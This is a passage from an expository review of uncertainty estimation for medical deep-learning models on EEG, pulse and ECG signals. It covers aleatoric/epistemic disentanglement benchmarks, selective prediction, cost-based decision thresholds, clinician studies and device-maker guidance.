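Early results were encouraging. *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2022) reported that ensembles separated the two kinds of uncertainty best, in both regression and classification. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh then ran a much larger test on photographs in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024). Twelve of their 19 methods produced a spread of predictions that the entropy formula could split. On ImageNet, the rank correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates ranged from 0.78 to 0.99 across these twelve. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that both estimates put the images in the same order, so the split would add nothing.

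Some correlation is unavoidable, because ambiguous photographs are also rarer in the training set, but Mucsányi and colleagues put this amount at 0.45 or less. They did find a correlation of only 0.15 between a plain network's uncertainty and the score from the Mahalanobis method, which measures how far an image's internal features lie from those of the training images. That method was also the best at detecting altered photographs, but they had trained it on alterations of the same severity, and its lead disappeared on more severe ones.

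De Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, defend the separation of noise from ignorance against part of this criticism. If the noisy cases are also the unfamiliar ones, good estimates of noise and ignorance will be correlated. This could easily happen with pulse signals, for instance if a network trained on resting patients is used on someone who is walking. A fairer test is to change one kind of uncertainty and check whether the estimate of the other stays the same.

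### The same test on EEG

De Jong and colleagues applied this test to photographs, wine measurements, and EEG recordings from nine people who imagined one of four movements. They varied ignorance by training on between 1% and 100% of the data, and noise by shuffling between none and all of the training labels. For the EEG task, they trained separate networks for each person. The table shows how strongly each estimate from a ten-network ensemble correlated with the error rate.

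| Cause of the errors | Aleatoric estimate | Epistemic estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Less training data | −0.97 (ideal: 0) | 0.98 (ideal: 1) |
| More label noise | 1.00 (ideal: 1) | 0.93 (ideal: 0) |

Each estimate responded to both kinds of uncertainty, not just its own. The epistemic estimate did much better on ImageNet, with a correlation of only 0.02 under label noise, so the problem is not inherent in the formula. The researchers suggest that EEG was especially difficult because of noisy signals, noisy labels and small datasets, which are all common in medicine.

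Averaging the four gaps between the actual and ideal correlations gives a single error score, where 0 is a perfect separation. A method that reported its total uncertainty as both the noise and the ignorance could score 0.5. On the EEG data, the ensemble scored 0.53 and dropout 0.61. Only Flipout, a variational method that puts a distribution on the last layers' weights, beat 0.5, with a score of 0.45.

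This test may penalize the epistemic estimate slightly too much. Shuffled labels carry less information, so a network trained on them should have higher epistemic uncertainty. For example, with 100 independent windows, the standard error is about 2 percentage points when estimating a 95% probability of AF, but nearly 5 when estimating a 70% probability. The score also depends on correlation, so a tiny but steady rise counts as much as a large one.

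The failure of the aleatoric estimate is harder to justify. The estimated noise went up as training data was added, even though more training data can't make an EEG recording noisier. A likely reason is that networks trained on very few examples fit them perfectly and then give extreme probabilities, which have low entropy. A network has to learn how noisy a signal is, so ignorance in the model also affects its estimate of the noise.

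Starting from a pretrained network can make the two kinds of uncertainty harder to separate. When de Jong and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of the same pretrained image network, the copies barely disagreed, and the aleatoric and epistemic estimates became almost interchangeable. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) describes a related problem, epistemic collapse, in which epistemic uncertainty vanishes as the network grows. A hospital that adapts a large pretrained ECG model could therefore see low epistemic uncertainty for every patient, including patients unlike those in the training data.

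### Comparing the estimates with a known answer

None of these experiments shows what the correct epistemic uncertainty would have been. In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) built test problems for which they could calculate it. They took the inputs of 13 real datasets but generated the target values from known distributions of functions and known noise.

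One definition divides the uncertainty of a prediction under squared error into three parts. Suppose the noise in a blood-pressure reading has a variance of 100. The functions that still fit the training data give predictions with a variance of 16, and the network's own prediction is 6 mmHg from their average, which adds 36. The total is 152, of which 16 + 36 = 52 is epistemic. An ensemble's disagreement could at best reveal the 16, because all its members may share the error that adds the other 36.

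For most of the 17 methods tested, the epistemic estimates followed the spread of plausible functions more closely than the full epistemic uncertainty they were meant to estimate. SNGP, the distance-based method from the section on unfamiliar data, was one of the two that came closest to the full uncertainty. This agrees with its good results on prostate-cancer records. However, the 13 datasets were tables of numbers, so the finding still needs testing on waveforms.

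Wizgall and colleagues also criticize the common practice of judging estimates of epistemic uncertainty by how well they detect unfamiliar data. A method can pass that test with wrong estimates and might fail it even with perfect ones. Detection is still the right thing to measure for a hospital that only wants to detect unfamiliar recordings.

Another approach is to train a separate part of the network for each kind of uncertainty. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) uses two parts that share no weights, training one to predict reducible errors and the other to predict lasting ambiguity in the labels. On five benchmarks, this greatly reduced the correlation between the two estimates without worsening the predictions, and the aleatoric estimates tracked the ambiguity of the labels. This is the best current argument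 that the two kinds of uncertainty can be separated. But the method needs data that show how ambiguous each case is, such as labels from several experts, and most collections of medical signals have only one label per window.

### What the split achieved in sleep scoring

If the split works, aleatoric uncertainty should be best at finding windows that experts score differently, and epistemic uncertainty at finding recordings unlike the training data. Total uncertainty should be best at finding errors, since both noise and ignorance can cause them. Sørensen and colleagues tested all three predictions on their mouse and rat recordings, and also tried to detect windows that a scorer had marked as containing artefacts.

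The first three columns of results give the ranking score, for which guessing scores 0.5. For selective prediction on the shifted recordings, the last column gives the error rate among the windows left after rejecting the most uncertain ones, averaged over all possible rejection rates. Each cell lists results for total, epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, in that order. A single network has no epistemic part, so it has only one result.

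| Network and method | Unfamiliar recordings | Artefacts | Scorers disagree | Remaining errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-Sleep, single | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.76 | 5.4% |
| U-Sleep, ensemble | 0.81 / 0.80 / 0.79 | 0.51 / 0.54 / 0.50 | 0.77 / 0.69 / 0.80 | 2.7% / 3.1% / 3.3% |
| U-Sleep, MultiSWAG | 0.83 / 0.81 / 0.82 | 0.56 / 0.63 / 0.53 | 0.76 / 0.66 / 0.79 | 2.6% / 3.2% / 3.2% |
| CNN-GRU, single | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.75 | 5.5% |
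| CNN-GRU, ensemble | 0.81 / 0.83 / 0.79 | 0.57 / 0.57 / 0.57 | 0.76 / 0.69 / 0.77 | 3.6% / 4.1% / 3.7% |
| CNN-GRU, MultiSWAG | 0.84 / 0.80 / 0.83 | 0.69 / 0.74 / 0.68 | 0.74 / 0.61 / 0.76 | 4.8% / 4.8% / 5.2% |

Total uncertainty worked best for rejecting errors in both ensembles. When the U-Sleep ensemble rejected windows by total entropy, the error rate on the windows it kept was 2.7%, compared with the 11% expected if it had rejected windows at random. Total uncertainty was only slightly better than its separate parts, and with several methods that explore a single basin, the epistemic part did slightly better on CNN-GRU. Still, a clinic that wants to pass doubtful windows to a person gains little or nothing from splitting the uncertainty.

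The epistemic part was no better than the others at detecting unfamiliar recordings, although it is supposed to be the best at this. De Jong and colleagues got an even weaker result in their EEG experiments. They left one imagined movement out of the training data and tried to detect it by its uncertainty. The ensemble's aleatoric and epistemic estimates both scored 0.52, hardly better than guessing.

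More surprisingly, the epistemic part of the uncertainty detected artefacts better than the aleatoric part in most comparisons, even though noise in a window seems a textbook source of aleatoric uncertainty. This is perhaps because the networks had seen few artefacts of this kind in training, which would make the artefacts unfamiliar as well as noisy. The single U-Sleep network was less uncertain about artefacts than about other windows, possibly because a moving animal is usually awake, so an artefact can make the right answer more obvious.

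### When experts disagree

The aleatoric part clearly outperformed the epistemic part only on the scorer-disagreement task. Even there, it beat total uncertainty by only 0.01 to 0.03 in the table, and Sørensen and colleagues found no consistent advantage across all their methods. Averaging over networks also helped little. With total uncertainty, the ensembles scored 0.77 and 0.76, and the single networks scored 0.76 and 0.75.

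The reason may be that averaging mainly adds information about the networks, while the scorers' disagreement comes from the signal and the scoring rules. Suppose one window lies on the border between two sleep stages, and every network gives the stages 60% and 40%. Another window is easy for experts but unfamiliar to the networks. Two networks give one stage 95%, and the other two give it 5%. The total entropy is 0.97 bits for the borderline window and 1 bit for the easy one, so it wrongly ranks the easy window as more ambiguous. The average of the networks' individual entropies is 0.97 bits for the borderline window and 0.29 bits for the easy one, which is the right order. A single network can represent the ambiguity of the borderline window by giving 60% and 40%.

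A single scorer labelled all the training recordings, so every network may have learned that person's habits, and averaging the networks can't show where other experts would score differently.

Expert disagreement is also an imperfect test of aleatoric uncertainty. De Jong and colleagues point out that people may disagree because a case is hard to read, even though the signal contains the answer, in which case the uncertainty would be epistemic. With only two scorers, agreement also depends heavily on chance. If each is equally likely to choose either of two stages, they will agree half the time, so half of the most ambiguous windows will look unambiguous. Even a perfect estimate of ambiguity would then get a ranking score below 1.

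### Noise that causes no doubt

The rule "repeat the recording if the aleatoric part is high" also assumes that noise makes the network uncertain. In *Effect of Photoplethysmogram Artifacts on Uncertainty in Atrial Fibrillation Detection*, Sološenko, Vargova and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption with two AF detectors they had trained on wrist recordings from 34 heart patients. They simulated 25-second pulse signals and added artefacts of known type and length.

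On clean signals, the convolutional network detected 92% of the AF cases. When the simulated sensor slipped for 12 of the 25 seconds, it detected only 40%, but the share of signals it flagged as uncertain, using conformal prediction at 90% coverage, rose only from 3% to 6%. The other detector used measures of pulse irregularity and an index of signal quality. Its flagged share rose from 7% to 34%, and it still detected 63% of the AF cases. The signal-quality index may partly explain the difference. These shares depend heavily on the coverage target (at 95%, the convolutional network flagged 27% of even the clean signals), but they suggest that a clinic deciding whether to repeat a recording should measure signal quality directly as well as check the network's uncertainty.

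### What counts as irreducible

Sološenko and colleagues chose not to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, because the boundary is often unclear. An artefact can look aleatoric because it behaves like random noise, but a better sensor or better signal processing can reduce it.

Whether uncertainty is irreducible depends on the length of the window as well as the sensor. Premature beats often follow a repeating pattern, while AF does not. A 10-second window may be too short to show the pattern, and then no network could be sure which of the two it contains. A one-minute window from the same watch might be long enough to tell them apart.

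The estimate of aleatoric uncertainty also depends on the network. In a small artificial example, de Jong and colleagues found that networks with too little training learned an overly simple boundary between the classes, and the resulting errors showed up as aleatoric uncertainty. They therefore caution in their review of biosignals that a clinician may well be able to read a recording to which a network assigns high aleatoric uncertainty, although in theory a second look should not help. The clinician may also know things the network was never given, such as the patient's history.

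Defenders of the split between data uncertainty and model uncertainty can argue that it is clear once the designer has fixed the sensor, the window and the filtering. This position is coherent and explains why the textbook *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) illustrates a successful split with data uncertainty that stays roughly constant while model uncertainty shrinks as the training set grows. But nobody knows the best possible rule for estimating blood pressure from a pulse wave, so nobody can check how much of the noise a network estimates would remain if the network were better.

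A clinic can test the narrower question of whether a second recording would settle an uncertain case. It could take two recordings from each of a few hundred patients with uncertain results, refitting the sensor in between, and confirm the diagnoses with an ECG. If the second recording usually gives a confident and correct answer, repeating is worthwhile, regardless of whether the network classifies the uncertainty as noise or ignorance.

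## Whether uncertainty estimates lead to better medical decisions

European guidelines count a systolic pressure of 140 mmHg or more as hypertensive. Suppose a network estimates 133 mmHg from a pulse signal, and a clinic must decide whether to send the patient home with a 24-hour blood-pressure monitor. If the predictive distribution is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 11.6 mmHg, the chance that the true pressure exceeds 140 mmHg is about 27%. If the standard deviation is 5 mmHg instead, the chance is about 8%.

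Whether 27% is high enough to act on depends on how bad each mistake would be. Say an unnecessary monitor costs 1 unit and missing a patient above 140 costs 4. Sending the monitor is then worthwhile whenever the chance is above 20%, because

threshold = cost of acting unnecessarily / (cost of acting unnecessarily + cost of a miss)

So the clinic sends a monitor if the network outputs a width of 11.6, but not if it outputs 5. If the correct width is 11.6 but the network outputs 5 for 1,000 such patients, the clinic sends no monitors and misses 273 patients with high pressure, at a cost of 1,092 units. Sending monitors to all 1,000 would have cost 727 units. The wrong width raised the cost by half, although the predicted pressures were the same.

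At this threshold, the choice of standard deviation changes the decision only for predictions between about 130 and 136 mmHg. A stricter threshold moves this range above 140 mmHg and reverses the mistake. With a prediction of 147 mmHg, the chance of exceeding 140 is 73% at a standard deviation of 11.6 and 92% at 5. A clinic that starts a drug at 90% and uses the smaller standard deviation would therefore treat patients whom it should have measured again.

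Correct probabilities also need a decision threshold that reflects the harm of each type of error. In the AF experiments of Bench and colleagues, isotonic regression improved the overall calibration of the smaller dropout network, but it also led to more missed AF windows, along with fewer false alarms. If a missed AF window is four times as harmful as a false alarm, and the device keeps its alarm threshold at 50%, recalibration raises the total harm per 1,000 windows from about 790 to 1,000 units. Under that assumption, the threshold should be 20%.

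Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* that most of these models give a single estimate of risk without its uncertainty. A single probability, if it is right, is enough for an immediate choice between acting and not acting. Five networks that all predict 27% lead to the same decision as five that predict 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 60%, which also average 27%. The disagreement becomes useful when the clinic has a third option, such as asking a specialist, who might determine which prediction is closest to the true risk.

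### Keeping only the confident predictions

That third option is the idea behind selective prediction. The program keeps its more confident predictions and passes the rest to a person or a second test. To judge an uncertainty estimate for this purpose, researchers sort the test cases by stated uncertainty, remove the most uncertain ones step by step, and plot the error rate among the cases that remain. With 1,000 windows and 100 errors, the curve might look like this:

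| Share of windows kept | Errors among them | Error rate | Error rate if rejected at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 10% | 10% |
| 80% | 52 | 6.5% | 10% |
| 60% | 26 | 4.3% | 10% |
| 40% | 12 | 3% | 10% |
| 20% | 4 | 2% | 10% |

Only the order of the windows affects this curve. Dividing all the scores of a two-class network by two turns a 92% probability of AF into 77%, but the order and the curve stay the same. However, a clinic that accepts AF diagnoses at 90% and refers everything less certain would now send that window to a doctor. *Uncertainty Quantification Is Indispensable for Reliable Connectome-Based Graph Learning* (2026), a review of methods for brain networks, warns that underconfident models lead to "overly cautious clinical deferrals". A clinic can avoid this problem by referring a fixed share of windows, such as the most uncertain fifth, instead of using a fixed probability.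 It then needs only a good ranking, but it no longer controls the error rate if the patients change.

Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it, which is the average error rate over all shares kept. This number depends on accuracy as well as on the uncertainty estimate. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026) tested several methods on health records in which 1.9% of people had lung cancer. The area was 0.015 for their method, 0.024 for entropy and 0.039 for dropout. If the test set had the same share of cancers, a program that labelled everyone healthy, with no uncertainty estimate, would score about 0.019, which is better than dropout, even though it would miss every cancer.

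The curve also counts every error equally. *Practical Lessons on 12-Lead ECG Classification* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2020 competition on twelve-lead ECGs that covered 27 diagnoses and weighted each combination of true and predicted diagnosis by how harmful the confusion would be. Researchers could use such weights in a selective-prediction curve, so that rejecting a possible missed AF would count for more than rejecting a probable false alarm. None of the 41 ranked methods dealt with unknown diagnoses or unseen patients, where declining to answer would be especially useful.

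### The doctor has to do better on the rejected cases

Simulations of referral often report only the error rate among the cases kept, but the rejected cases still need an answer and tend to be the hard ones. In the table above, rejecting the most uncertain fifth sends 200 windows to a doctor, and the network would have been wrong about 48 of them. The total falls from 100 errors to 72 if the doctor is wrong about 10% of those windows, but rises to 112 if the doctor is wrong about 30%. Referral reduces errors only if the doctor's error rate on these windows is below 24%, and a doctor's accuracy on ordinary recordings does not reliably predict that rate.

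Workload can also be a problem. A watch that analyses 25-second windows all day and rejects a fifth of them produces about 690 rejected windows per wearer per day, which no clinic will read. The watch can instead wait for a cleaner signal, which is a sensible use of selective prediction as long as AF isn't more likely during the rejected periods. If episodes tend to start during exercise, when the signal is worst, the watch could have a very low error rate on the windows it keeps and still miss the episodes.

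### Two studies on recorded signals

Several experiments in earlier sections simulated rejecting uncertain predictions and found a clear benefit, especially in sleep scoring. Studies closer to a clinical task often show that uncertainty is higher on difficult signals but do not simulate rejection.

An example from 2022 is *Quantifying deep neural network uncertainty for atrial fibrillation detection with limited labels*, by Chen, Javadi and colleagues (2022). They had a large store of ECGs from an intensive-care unit in Canada but few expert labels. They therefore trained a network on labelled ECGs from elsewhere, used it to label 84,614 ten-second segments, and trained new networks on those imperfect labels. One version also removed labels that looked wrong during training. For uncertainty, they used dropout and a second technique, which hides a random 10% of the signal several times and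 measures how much the prediction changes. They tested the networks on segments labelled by physicians:

| Training labels and method | AF segments found | AF alarms that were correct | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All labels, single pass | 54% | 52% | 0.09 |
| All labels, dropout | 72% | 57% | 0.06 |
| Cleaned labels, single pass | 63% | 62% | 0.08 |
| Cleaned labels, dropout and masking | 77% | 59% | 0.06 |

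The uncertainty methods detected more atrial fibrillation because they averaged many predictions, so a clinic would get the same improvement without looking at the uncertainty estimates. About two in five alarms from the last network were still false.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether the networks' uncertainty estimates were higher on segments that physicians could not label. Physicians declined to name a rhythm for 87 of 984 segments, nearly always because of noise. Uncertainty was higher on these segments than on the labelled ones, with p-values below 0.0005. With 87 segments in one group and 869 in the other, however, a ranking score of about 0.61 is enough to reach such a p-value, and guessing scores 0.5. The result therefore shows that a difference exists, but not that a threshold would catch most of the unreadable segments. Referring those 87 segments to physicians would also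 be pointless, since physicians had already been unable to read them and the patient needs a new recording.

A segment that a network leaves unlabelled is also different from one that physicians disagree about. Two physicians labelled the segments, and a third settled disputes. Agreement between the two was high (a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). Chen and colleagues did not compare the networks' uncertainty with the disputes. The sleep-scoring results suggest that uncertainty can help find recordings that experts read differently, but cardiologists may disagree about ECGs for different reasons than experts scoring sleep.

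*Application of deep learning towards automated electromyographic wave classification for neuromonitoring* (Musholt, Musholt and Kortus, 2026) applies deep learning to recordings from thyroid surgery. During the operation, surgeons stimulate the nerves that control the vocal cords and record the muscle's electrical response. If the response at the end is less than half of what it was at the start, the vocal cord on that side may be paralysed, and the surgeon may change the plan for the other side to avoid paralysing both. This comparison depends on correct labels for the nerve, side and time, but staff add them by hand during the operation and about 20% are wrong.

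The network checks those labels. It identified the nerve correctly in 95.7% of signals, the side in 97.7% and the time in 97.6%. It therefore got at least one answer wrong for between about 210 and 440 of the 4,891 test signals, depending on how often the errors coincided. When the network and the label disagree, either could be wrong, so it would help to know which of the network's answers are doubtful.

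Musholt and colleagues ran up to 30 dropout passes for each signal and found "moderate separation" between right and wrong answers. They propose that a person review signals above an uncertainty threshold, but they don't report how many errors this would catch or how many correct answers it would send for review. Their uncertainty score is a percentile, so a score of 90% means that the signal is more uncertain than about 90% of the training signals. This is enough to rank signals, but it doesn't give the chance of an error. Since uncertainty tends to be lower for signals a network has trained on, more than a tenth of new signals may well score above 90%.

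The signals were divided at random between the training and test sets, so signals from the same operation could be in both. The results for a new patient may therefore be worse. Some errors would also be hard for a reviewer to fix. Signals from two of the nerves can look so similar that even an experienced surgeon can hardly tell them apart without seeing the other signals from the same operation.

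### Watching clinicians decide

Even a well-designed simulation assumes that doctors respond to the uncertainty as intended. *Decoding uncertainty for clinical decision-making* (Tsaneva-Atanasova, Pederzanil and Laviola, 2025) argues that handling uncertainty properly can make clinical decisions significantly more accurate and robust, but it covers medical models in general and mostly discusses potential benefits. It also calls for developers to test decision-support systems in real settings and check that patients do better, which requires observing what doctors do.

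Wang and colleagues ran a small study with five medical experts, using images of blood cells rather than time series. In each of nine questions, the experts saw an image, a neural network's answer and an uncertainty score, and said how far they agreed with the answer. Three answers were correct with low uncertainty, three were wrong with high uncertainty, and three were wrong with low uncertainty. The experts agreed with the network in 12 of their 30 responses to wrong answers. Wang and colleagues conclude that uncertainty scores alone are not enough to prevent overreliance.

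That may be true, but the 12 cases don't establish it. Half of the 30 wrong answers came with a low uncertainty score, which meant the network was probably right as far as the experts could tell. If they mostly agreed with the network on those images, they were using the score sensibly and the problem was the score. No group saw the answers without scores, so the scores could have reduced overreliance, increased it or had no effect. The sample is also small. Even if all 30 responses were independent, the 95% interval for the rate of agreement would run from about 25% to 58%.

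The experts then saw a map of where the uncertainty came from. To make it, the method tries to rebuild the image from the network's internal features, much like the vital-sign forecasts described earlier, and gives more weight to errors in the parts that matter most to the prediction. After seeing the map, the experts tended to become more confident in correct answers and less confident in wrong answers with high uncertainty. The effect was mixed for wrong answers with low uncertainty. In four cases, an expert became more confident because the map matched their own sources of doubt, so a plausible explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing.

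Explanations of uncertainty may be more useful for choosing the next test. In an example from the lung-cancer records, the network wrongly predicted cancer, with an uncertainty of 0.916. More than half of that uncertainty came from the entry "smoker: yes". An oncologist commented that the doctor needed to know how much the man smoked, not just whether he did. For a pulse signal, a similar explanation might identify the few seconds when the sensor slipped, and the wearer could then tighten the strap.

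Other studies measure perceptions or skills rather than decisions. In *The Effect of Explainable AI and Uncertainty Quantification on Medical Students' Perspectives*, Toh, Cai and colleagues looked at how students perceive AI in a cancer-screening case. *Uncertainty Aware LLM Enhances Explainable Diagnosis* reports that clinicians became better at recognising and explaining uncertainty when they used a language model that indicates when the evidence for a diagnosis is insufficient. This is encouraging, but a doctor who explains the uncertainty well can still choose the wrong treatment.

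A convincing test of uncertainty estimates for signals would randomly assign doctors to see the recording alone, with a prediction, or with a prediction and its uncertainty. It would need far more answers than Wang and colleagues collected. Each group would need about 350 independent answers for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in wrong agreement from 40% to 30%.

### Can an average vouch for one reading?

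Sceptics doubt that better experiments of this kind would solve the main problem. *UQMIA* (2026), a tutorial on medical imaging, notes that performance measured over a population gives limited information about how reliable an individual prediction is. Ciaran Bench, who led the PPG comparisons, goes further in the title of a 2026 preprint, which calls uncertainty quantification in deep learning "unsatisfactory for clinical applications and complex decision making". In a set of slides, *Evaluating uncertainty calibration in deep learning*, Desai and Bench state that if a decision rests on a few predictions, the uncertainty should be calibrated for each one. They add that current techniques do not account for this.

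A doctor treats one patient, often on the basis of one reading, but calibration scores are averages over many patients. Suppose a network gives each of 100 patients a 27% chance of having a blood pressure above 140. Half of them have stiff arteries and a true chance of 50%, and the other half have a true chance of 4%. The network is perfectly calibrated, yet its probability is badly wrong for every patient. Testing it on more patients like these would still give an average of 27%, and training doesn't help if the network can't tell the two groups apart.

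But in this example, the averaged probability of 27% does improve decisions. With the same costs as before, sending no monitors to these 100 patients would miss 27 people and cost 108 units. A clinic that acts on the averaged probability sends everyone a monitor, which costs 73 units. If the clinic knew who had stiff arteries, it would send monitors only to those 50 patients, and the total cost would be 33 units, including the cost of missing two people in the other group. The averaged probability therefore achieves less than half of the possible saving.

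The sceptical argument also applies to much of medicine. Doctors routinely use risk scores and blood tests whose reliability is known only from groups of patients. When a doctor tells someone that an operation has a 2% risk, the figure comes from other people who had the operation. If this is acceptable, a network's 27% can't be rejected only because it also describes a group.

A narrower objection remains, and researchers can test it. A risk score is usually based on people whom the doctor would consider similar to the patient, whereas a network's 27% describes everyone who received the same output, which may include clean and noisy signals, young and old people, and different sensors. If the probabilities are wrong within groups that a doctor can easily recognise, the doctor has good reason to distrust them. The evidence on new patients and devices suggests that this happens often, so the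 sceptics are right about many current systems even if their general argument is too broad.

### What the measurement institutes recommend

Harris and colleagues, including Bench, wrote their good practice guide for device makers and for clinicians who use the results. The guide agrees with much of the sceptical case. It calls individual reliability the most effective way to assess uncertainty, because it reflects how doctors are likely to use a model, and says that the field still lacks robust measures of it. But the guide also says that a prediction is incomplete without a stated uncertainty. Leaving the uncertainty out would give the doctor even less information without making any single reading more reliable.

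The guide advises device makers to start with the kind of statement the user needs, such as an interval for blood pressure or a probability for AF, and choose techniques that can provide it. The maker then tests each technique with a range of settings, checking reliability at different levels of stated uncertainty and within groups of patients or signals, and picks the option that best balances this small-scale reliability with accuracy. The guide also recommends plotting stated against observed uncertainty to see where a model is overconfident, and generally prefers methods that cover both noise and the model's own limitations. It warns makers to check that their data meet a method's assumptions, since testing on new patients may violate some of them.

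The advice on groups is the most valuable part because it addresses the narrower objection. For PPG, skin tone is an obvious characteristic to check. During the Covid pandemic, doctors noticed that pulse oximeters gave inaccurate oxygen readings for patients with dark skin. The project behind the guide also trained models to predict skin tone from the pulse signals of 823 people. The models predicted the right class on a six-step scale 55% of the time and came within one step 96% of the time. The labels were subjective, but the signal clearly depends on skin tone, so a network's errors could too. A maker who reports only overall coverage could miss intervals that are too narrow for people with dark skin.

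The guide suggests grouping by diagnosis for classification and by signal quality for regression. Even perfect probabilities look unreliable when grouped by diagnosis, so grouping by signal quality, age, skin tone and sensor would be better for both tasks.

The guide leaves it to future work to decide how uncertain a prediction must be before a device discards it. A maker could assign penalties to a miss, a false alarm and a repeat recording, then calculate the average penalty for each possible cut-off on patients whose data weren't used for training. The comparison should include simple alternatives, such as sending everyone for an ECG or ignoring the uncertainty. If using the uncertainty estimate doesn't lower the average penalty compared with these alternatives, it doesn't improve decisions, even if it is well calibrated.
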